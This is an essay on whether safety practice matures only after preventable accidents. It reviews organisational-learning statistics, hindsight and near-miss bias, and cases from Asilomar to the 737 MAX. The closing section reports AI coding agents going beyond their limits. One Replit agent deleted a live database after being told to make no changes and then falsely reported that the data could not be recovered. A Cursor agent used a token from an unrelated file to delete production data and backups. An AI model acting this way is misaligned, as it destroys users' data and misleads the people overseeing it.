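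*My Accident or Yours*, a later study of the same industry by Dahlin and Baum, lists four ways to learn from failure. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or comply with rules that regulators write after studying accidents across the industry. The last two depend on someone having the authority to investigate, which may be why Dahlin and Baum stress the importance of third parties.

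### Apparent learning in random numbers

One of the best-known results in this literature comes from Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010), which studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. It reports that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. Madsen and Desai used each organisation's running totals of successes and failures to predict whether its next launch would fail. The launch records were good because failed launches are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

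Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that a model of this kind can produce such a result even when nobody has learned anything. They simulated a series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In one series with six failures, the model estimated that each past failure had reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points, although the chance was only 1% to begin with and never changed. When they repeated the simulation, the results were statistically significant about half the time, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test.

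The error comes from using both running totals at once. If the attempts are grouped by the number of earlier failures, every attempt in a group succeeds except the last. Failure therefore always comes when the total of past successes is at its highest for that group, so successes appear to increase the risk. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the model has to offset this apparent increase, which makes past failures appear to reduce the risk.

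A second problem is that the usual significance tests assume a series will not wander far from where it started, but a running total can, because it keeps the effect of every past event.

Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. In the standard model, hospitals seemed to learn from these deaths. But when the researchers assigned the deaths to patients at random, the apparent learning was twice as strong.

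A safer method is to count only recent failures. When Bennett and Snyder used it on about 111,600 transplants, the result changed direction. If a patient had died within a day, the next patient at the same hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die that soon, compared with an average risk of about 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. The records identified hospitals but not surgeons, so individual surgeons may still have learned.

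The new method also works when learning does occur. In another simulation, Bennett and Snyder made each recent failure lower the risk by one percentage point, and the method's estimates averaged that amount.

They list the airline, railroad and launch studies among those with similar models, but did not reanalyse them and do not claim to have refuted them. The airline study is probably less vulnerable, because its main measure covers only three years of past events. The launch study uses running totals of both successes and failures, so it is closer to the model that failed. The prize committee wrote in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) that the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions". It added that, without a correction, researchers can learn more from close observation of a few organisations than from these large samples.

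Studies based on such close observation had long been more pessimistic. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of the failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason not to report failures, which leaves their organisations with less to learn from.

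The prize committee's judgement is too harsh on the study of mines near disasters, because that study does not depend on running totals of each mine's own successes and failures. The judgement seems fair when applied to the claim that organizations learn better from failure than from success.

### Nuclear accidents became rarer, but the worst did not disappear

Nuclear power has had too few accidents for researchers to compare individual companies. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for changes across the industry, using 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. They estimated the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. For most of the analysis they used accidents that cost at least $20 million, and they divided the number of accidents each year by the number of operating reactors.

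The rate of accidents per nuclear reactor fell from the 1970s onwards. It dropped further after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then levelled off at two or three accidents a year for every 1,000 reactors. A Poisson model with separate trends before and after Chernobyl fitted the data better than one with a single trend.

Accidents changed in size after Three Mile Island in 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 after. The most expensive accidents, however, became far more expensive. Fukushima in 2011 accounts for almost 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

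Accident costs since 1980 are so uneven that the distribution Wheatley and colleagues fitted to them has no finite average. The next very large accident could cost more than all the others combined. Whether harm has fallen therefore depends on how it is measured. Accidents are less frequent and the typical one costs less, but a single accident can account for most of the total cost over decades.

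The industry's response to Three Mile Island may have caused part of this change, but a comparison of two periods is weak evidence for that. Wheatley and colleagues think that companies improved safety and also began to report more of their small accidents. Better reporting would lower the median cost even if no reactor became safer. The researchers also tested the break around 1980 on the same data in which they had noticed it, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The accident rate was also already falling before Chernobyl.

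The growth in the largest accidents is just as hard to interpret. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety measures in complex systems may suppress small failures while allowing larger ones, a view close to Charles Perrow's. But far fewer reactors existed before 1980, so a rare catastrophe had less opportunity to occur. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) studied precursors as well as accidents, which gave them more events to analyze. They too found that the largest events form a separate group, in which a failure runs out of control.

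### What the results say about preventable accidents

These studies mainly provide evidence about causation and effect. The best of them shows that a disaster can make nearby mines safer for a time, and Madsen's results suggest that the improvement may not last unless something renews it. The studies provide less evidence about response, because researchers usually infer from a fall in accidents that practice changed and rarely observe what managers did. The effect of a new law that follows a focusing event, for example, is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed in the same year.

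None of the studies tests whether the accidents were preventable, although that may affect how much people learn. *Learning from Failures* (Anand and Mukherjee, 2024) distinguishes between slip-ups and gaps in knowledge. According to the summary of this research in Gaskell's *How We Learn From Failure Defines Innovation*, organisations learned more from design failures, which mostly came from gaps in knowledge, than from process failures, which were mostly slip-ups. If this holds for serious accidents, people learn least from those they should have known how to avoid, which would count against the view that preventable accidents bring good practice.

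The studies cannot show that an accident is necessary either. Haunschild and Sullivan left out 929 observations of airlines with no accident or incident in the previous three years, because there were no causes to classify. They adjusted their estimates for this, but the results do not show whether those airlines improved just as quickly without an accident.

Most of the evidence also comes from industries where technology changes slowly and the law requires companies to report accidents. A coal mine uses much the same equipment from year to year, so past accidents are a good guide to future dangers. Inspectors record deaths and hours worked, which lets researchers calculate a rate. Schulze, Barlow and Angus argue more generally in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that organisations have shown they can learn where failures are rare and have clear causes, but that much less is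 known about settings where failures are common and hard to explain.

AI agents are closer to the second kind of setting. A developer may replace its model several times in three years, the period over which Haunschild and Sullivan counted an airline's accidents, and few outsiders can compare the number of incidents with the amount of use. Staff turnover may matter less than in a mine, because a software correction stays in place when the person who wrote it leaves. But the correction may no longer work if a new model behaves differently from the old one.

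## Experiments on hindsight and near misses

People usually judge whether an accident was preventable after they know how it ended. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much that knowledge changes their judgement. They have also studied near misses, which tend to bias people the other way, making a danger look smaller than it is.

### How an outcome comes to look likely

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group did not know the actual outcome. For each of the other four groups, the passage included an extra sentence that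 presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three of these groups read a false outcome.

Students who were told no result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those told no result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the reported result seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

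The result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated this fact's relevance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale if they knew no result and 5.8 if they thought the British had won. An engineer's old memo about a valve may likewise seem more important once the valve has failed.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. The bias shrank only to 9.2 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who did not know the result, and were off by 8.7 points. An investigator who tries to ignore an accident's outcome will probably fail too.

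Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, volunteers estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for the events they believed had happened. An engineer who tells an inquiry "I always worried about that valve" may sincerely misremember how worried they were.

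Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large bias of 0.60 standard deviations. Reports from 2024 and 2025 found no effect, but both also examined depressive symptoms and may describe the same study. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The bias is probably real, but nobody can predict its size in a particular inquiry.

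Part of the shift may also be reasonable. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier experiments in which people who showed the bias also made better estimates about new objects. Investigators likewise learn from an accident how a machine fails, but they make a mistake when they assume that the engineers knew it beforehand.

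### The same flood, before and after

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of a safety precaution. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and dam the river. An operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage.

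The students had to apply a rule that American courts use for negligence, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Here the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee, and 24% of them voted to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after the city had hired nobody and a runaway barge had caused a flood. Although instructed to consider only what the city knew when it decided, 57% of the jurors held it liable. The judge also warned about half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out, but this made almost no difference.

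With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Some of it may arise because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Blame probably doesn't explain all of it, because the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

The testimony supports the committee. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the bridge. If a flood required both high water and a blockage, its probability was below 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski add that people may also underestimate dangers that have not yet happened.

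The Duluth flood was preventable if the term requires only a warning and an affordable remedy. A memo from the city's own disaster commission had described how debris could cause a flood and suggested a winter operator. Yet three-quarters of those who heard this beforehand thought the operator was not worth the money. Showing that an accident was preventable therefore does not show that anyone was careless.

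### Good decisions with bad results

People also judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds, a tendency called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a series of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

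Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the gap smaller. Near the end of the study, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they did not. So Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have inside knowledge. In one case, a man turned down $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

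Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who said outcomes should not.

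That view is sometimes right. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision, because the people in charge may have had information that outsiders lack. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have never worked out systematically when an outcome is evidence about the decision behind it. For accidents, a bad outcome is a good reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence of a bad decision once investigators have learned what the decision-makers knew.

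Hindsight can also weaken the response to an accident. If the accident seems obvious afterward, managers may blame whoever missed it and see no reason to change their own beliefs about what is dangerous. Fischhoff thought people who underestimate how much the past surprised them will learn little from it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on his paper, describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

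### Why near misses reassure people

People who judge decisions by their results will also approve of reckless decisions that turn out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because people count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards, even when the statistical risk has not changed.

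In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students chose the daily operations of a simulated space mission and could consult estimates of damage to the wheels. All the students read the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who learned of a near miss judged the risky choice more favourably.

Professional risk experts can make the same mistake. In later studies of flood and hurricane risks by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, both they and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise.

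The effect of a near miss seems to depend on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes a disaster that almost happened from one that could have happened but did not. A homeowner who thinks "the flood stopped an inch below the door" sees the house as vulnerable and may take more care, while one who thinks "the storm came and the house was fine" sees it as resilient. A pilot or engineer who reports a near miss should therefore say how close it came to causing harm and how luck prevented it.

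*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), an experiment with real money, did not find that near misses encourage risk-taking. Its 160 participants watched a roulette wheel on which one of 18 fields meant a large loss. When the wheel stopped right beside that field, they did not significantly change the price they privately put on insurance. When they traded insurance with one another in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near loss and offered slightly more. But everyone knew the odds, and a near loss on a fair wheel gives no information about the next spin. Engineers rarely know the odds of a failure, so they have more to interpret in a near miss and can more easily misinterpret it.

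Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each time it appears. About 35% of teams (0.9^10) would see it appear ten times without a disaster, and many of them would conclude that the fault was tolerable.

This helps explain why precursors often fail to change practice. After the Davis-Besse incident, the precursor to Three Mile Island, people might easily have concluded that operators could cope with a stuck valve.

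### A test based on dated documents

Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for an accident investigation board. Fischhoff's students read a single paragraph, whereas a board may spend months on an accident, employ specialists and test the equipment. Board members also discuss their conclusions, and Kamin and Rachlinski did not know whether group discussion would reduce hindsight bias. They do cite studies that found the bias in surgeons and other doctors, so expertise does not fully protect against it. A board may also face pressure to blame someone, which these experiments did not reproduce.

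Boards could write down reasons why events might have turned out differently, a technique that has partly worked in other experiments. A stronger precaution is to judge preventability only from documents dated before the incident that name both its mechanism and an available remedy. This excludes recollections, for the reason the Nixon study shows.

Investigators also need to count similar warnings that were not followed by an accident. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says his work drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how hindsight led people to blame a naval commander for missing signals "buried in noise". The engineers' memos before Three Mile Island pass the test of date and mechanism, but investigators still have to compare them with the thousands of other reports that plants filed. They need to do the same for any alerts that preceded the intrusion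 at Hugging Face.

A count of warnings must separate those that people acted on from those they ignored. In an invented example, a water company's engineers file 300 reports of worn pump seals over five years. Managers replace the seals in 200 cases, and none of those pumps fails. They do nothing in the other 100, and two of those pumps burst, each causing $2 million of damage. Then another pump with a worn seal bursts and floods a street.

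Dividing two bursts by 300 reports gives a risk of less than 1%, but this makes the warnings look less useful than they were, because replacing seals may have prevented other bursts. It is better to count only the 100 reports that were ignored, which gives a risk of 2%. At that rate, ignoring a report costs an average of $40,000 in damage. If a new seal costs $5,000, the managers should have replaced the old one, and they had the figures to know this before the street flooded. If a new seal costs $60,000, leaving the old one in place was a reasonable decision, despite the flood.

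The first accident of its kind has no such rate, so investigators have to rely on near misses or on estimates recorded beforehand. They also have to decide which warnings count as similar, and anyone who knows what failed can define the category narrowly enough to make the warning about that failure stand out. It is better to include every report from the same channel, or to have someone who does not know the outcome sort the reports.

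The test can also miss accidents that were preventable. Employees may have given a warning only in conversation, and the company may have deleted its records or kept them private. If investigators find no dated warning, they should describe the accident as not proven preventable, unless they have good reason to think the records are complete.

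## Cases that do not fit the pattern

Biologists in the 1970s and much of the world's computer industry in the 1990s adopted strict precautions before the technology had hurt anyone, which contradicts the claim that safety practice matures only after a preventable accident. Some organisations suffered a serious accident and did not keep what they had learned, and one industry had two catastrophic crashes decades after its practice had matured. Defenders of the pattern can answer each case, and some of their answers are good.

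### Gene splicing before anyone came to harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

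Not everyone was so cautious. That August, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told Andrew Lewis, a young government virologist, the ways he could force him to share some hybrid viruses. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards first.

By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made DNA much easier to join. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

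About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and required the scientists it funded to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily. In 1981 NIH withdrew some grants from Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA who had used recombinant DNA on two patients without approval.

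The first death that doctors clearly attributed to recombinant DNA technology came in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial. The binding rule therefore came about 23 years before the first serious incident. Regulators monitored gene therapy trials more closely after his death, so gene therapy partly fits the usual pattern. But the scientists at Asilomar were worried about a different danger, that hazardous organisms would escape from laboratories. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident.

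Accidents in neighbouring fields probably made the danger of recombinant DNA easier to imagine, so a defender of the pattern can argue that biologists had already learned from them. SV40 had contaminated polio vaccine given to millions of people, and NIH had dedicated a building to scientists who caught fatal diseases in their research. But neither case involved recombinant DNA, and the evidence available in 1973 did not suggest that the contaminated vaccine had changed cancer rates. Counting accidents in any related field would also leave almost no possible exceptions to the pattern.

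The objection that the danger was never real is harder to answer. Berg and Singer, who both helped organise the conference, accept that the scientists who saw no risk were right. NIH has since relaxed its rules, and most of these experiments are now unregulated. Some high schools teach them. If strict containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have followed when the rules were relaxed, but none did.

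In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) points out that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, and that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She is less sure that the 1975 precautions would have worked. One of them was a weakened strain of bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, but it turned out to be hardier than its makers thought. Suppose dangerous organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures would halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

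Asilomar refutes the claim that people never act before an accident, but it does not show that they will act well against a danger that turns out to be real. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for the disputes of 2004, because people had money or deep moral convictions at stake. In 1975 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before an entrenched opposition had formed. According to Collingridge, a technology is still easy to change at that early stage.

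### Repairs before the year 2000

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on this problem. Worldwide estimates run as high as $500 billion. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere when the date arrived, though some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time.

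When nothing goes wrong, it may be because a precaution worked or because nobody needed it. The committee thought the money spent on Y2K was well spent. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had expressed doubts beforehand, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of it was wasted, because countries that did little had no serious failures either. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing.

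The committee admitted that the calm abroad was somewhat surprising. It suggested that late starters had learned from countries ahead of them and made repairs faster than expected, and that multinational companies had helped the countries where they operated. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman added that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. These explanations make the comparison between countries less clear-cut than Quiggin suggests. For example, a software company that corrects its product for American customers can send the same correction to Italy.

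They don't explain the forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests late in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Quiggin also thinks that people could have recognised the exaggeration during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, in systems that already worked with later dates. Since no critical system had failed, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was that none would. This inference was good but not certain. If five critical failures were coming, each with a 35% chance of appearing in 1999, there was a 12% chance that none would appear that year. With ten, the chance falls to about 1%. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against many failures in 2000 but weak evidence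 against a few. Repairs that companies had already made could also partly explain why no critical system failed in 1999.

He recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing things after they break. That works for a payroll error, which employees will notice, but it works badly when nobody can see the failure. From January to May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

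In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that repairs made sense for large organisations with critical systems that depended on dates. He objects to the rest, such as the advice that a board he sat on should check its microwave ovens. That distinction seems right. If so, the year 2000 problem was a real danger, and people put too much effort into it in some places and about enough in others.

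But everyone knew the date of the accident in advance, so managers could not hope that it would happen after they retired. This is unusual, and it helps defenders of the pattern. The repair was also a single campaign that did little to change how programmers worked. They went on producing memory-safety flaws, and many older systems will run out of room for the date in 2038. So the campaign shows that people will pay a great deal to prevent an accident, but it is a poor example of mature practice.

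### From Challenger to Columbia

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of Challenger's booster rockets against hot gas. The gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, but managers at both organisations decided to go ahead.

NASA then redesigned the joints and created a new safety office, and the next 87 flights returned safely. In January 2003, insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

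Foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures. Because those shuttles had landed safely, managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem, just as they had once come to accept damaged O-rings. This is the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described. The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster. The safety staff, for example, still depended on the shuttle programme for their funding.

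Defenders of the pattern can point out that the redesigned joints never failed again. Barry Turner expected this narrow kind of learning, and it probably saved lives. Defenders might add that NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88.

That improvement could easily be luck. If the risk per flight never changed, the one earlier loss was equally likely to fall on any of the 112 flights before Columbia's last, so it would have come by the 25th flight about 22% of the time. The record after 2003 is also weak evidence. Crews inspected their shuttles in orbit, and all 22 remaining flights landed safely, but a risk of one in 88 per flight would have given the same result 78% of the time.

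### A review board that lasted three years

In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that many US agencies used. President Biden responded with an order that called for a board to investigate serious cyberattacks, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security set up this board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in February 2022.

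The president wanted the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never published a review of it. The board did investigate how Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft's email service and read senior officials' messages. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

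A change of government is different from forgetting, and Microsoft could carry out the reforms it had promised, including tying part of its executives' pay to security, without the review board. But mature practice also requires an independent body to check it, and the United States had one for less than three years.

The NTSB has lasted much longer than the cyber board. One likely reason is that Congress made the NTSB independent by law in 1974, whereas the cyber board was created by a president's order and a memo could remove its members. The nuclear operators' institute founded after Three Mile Island has also lasted, and the utilities pay for it themselves. These cases suggest that a new institution survives when the people who can end it have a reason to keep it, though three institutions are not much evidence.

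### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners were among the safest machines in the world when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because an incorrect sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high.

The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Comparing them would have revealed the fault. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Boeing had told regulators that a similar system already worked well on a military tanker. But the two systems differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, including that the tanker's version compared two sensors.

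The second crash was even more clearly preventable. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA had identified the mechanism and had an obvious, though expensive, remedy, in an industry that had spent decades learning to act on warnings like this one.

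After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying new designs. Defenders of the pattern might say that the crashes confirm it, because MCAS was new and its safety practice had not yet matured. But almost any accident involves something new. If practice has to mature again for each new part, almost no accident can count as a failure of mature practice.

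Those who think accidents improved aviation can make a better reply by pointing to the accident rate. Mature practice keeps harm low without eliminating it, and US passenger airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025. The 737 MAX crashes are therefore weak evidence against their view, but stronger evidence against the assumption that a mature industry stays mature. The reforms that followed also seem to have been narrow. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, without killing anyone, because factory workers had not refitted its bolts. Congress had concentrated on how the FAA approved designs rather than on manufacturing.

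### Lessons that organisations did not keep

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind most famous disasters but did not act on them. They list six recurring conditions: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, reluctance to hear bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and passing responsibility down to operators. They call these "unlearned lessons" because organisations keep repeating them.

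Pressure to save time can undo a reform that everyone supports. In 1968, five years after the loss of the Thresher led to the SUBSAFE programme, the US Navy lost another submarine, the Scorpion, with 99 men aboard. Kroll and colleagues report that the navy had shortened the Scorpion's overhaul, leaving out safety work, to return it to service sooner. They count it as a loss within the programme, but Leveson, who credits SUBSAFE with a perfect record, excludes it because the navy had not certified the submarine. The navy had sent the Scorpion to sea without completing the precautions it adopted after the Thresher, though nobody has established why it sank, and the missing work may not have been to blame.

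An organization can also keep up a safety practice after it has stopped learning from it. Banks made much more use of stress tests, which estimate their losses in a crisis, after the 2008 financial crash. When a test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, its risk department changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds that had lost value as rates rose.

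Kroll and colleagues doubt that encouraging dissent is enough. Engineers spoke up before the Challenger launch, but it went ahead anyway. They suggest that managers also need to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Large internet companies have a version of this called site reliability engineering. A team sets an "error budget", a limit on how much failure it will accept. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Managers can still overrule the limit, but this is deliberately difficult.

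Companies use this method on frequent small failures, without waiting for a disaster, so it is another example of a practice that can mature early. But an internet company has a financial reason to prevent failures, because it loses money whenever its service is down. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure will have to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

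Their list has its own weakness because they chose well-known disasters and then looked for what went wrong. They say the same conditions are widespread in information technology, and most companies that rush have never had a disaster. Nobody can tell how much rushing adds to the risk without counting those companies.

### How famous cases create the pattern

The same problem affects the claim that safety practice matures only after an accident. Imagine 40 technologies, 20 of which had a serious incident. Safety practice matured in ten of those 20 and in ten of the 20 without an incident, so incidents made no difference. A writer who remembers only the technologies whose safety practice matured after an incident would have ten examples supporting the claim and no exceptions to it.

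A better-read writer might remember a few of the others too:

| What happened | Technologies | Remembered by the better-read writer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and reform | 10 | 9 |
| Incident only | 10 | 3 |
| Reform only | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |

Half of all reforms followed an incident, and half of all incidents led to reform. But this writer remembers 10 reforms, 9 of which followed an incident, and 12 incidents, 9 of which led to reform, so incidents look almost necessary for reform and nearly sufficient.

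Incidents might lead to reform. Suppose that 16 technologies had both an incident and a safety reform, four had only an incident, four had only a reform, and 16 had neither. Then 80% of the technologies with an incident had a reform, compared with 20% of those without one. The forgetful writer would now have 16 examples and no exceptions, and would be just as certain as before, because a list of confirming cases looks much the same whether or not the claim is true.

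Famous exceptions have the same limitation. Asilomar proves that practice can come before an accident, but not how often it does.

Even a complete list could mislead, because the threshold for a serious incident is lower than the threshold for mature practice. One death is enough to count as a serious incident, while mature practice has to meet several conditions at once. Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of its first serious incident in any year, and its practice takes 15 years to mature whether or not an incident occurs. About 96% of technologies would then have an incident before their practice matured (1 − 0.8^15), even though incidents had no effect on when it matured. The important question is whether practice matures sooner after an incident than it would have otherwise.

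Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing their technologies before knowing the outcomes. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the early 1970s until 1995, published hundreds of reports on technologies that worried legislators. A historian could take every technology in those reports and record which had a serious incident, which developed mature practice, and when. The sample would still over-represent technologies that had incidents, since some reached Congress only because something had already gone wrong, but it would include forgotten dangers that never materialised.

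## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most public reports of AI agents causing harm involve businesses that let an agent work on live data or laboratories that test how well agents can hack. The people involved left dated messages and logs, so it is often possible to check what they knew before anything went wrong.

### Agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's restore function. Programmers have kept test systems separate from live ones for decades. Replit had not done this for its users, and promised to do so within days.

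Nine months later something very similar happened to PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how the agent, working in a test environment, found that some login details did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation, including deletion, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a single command deleted both the live database and the backups in nine seconds.

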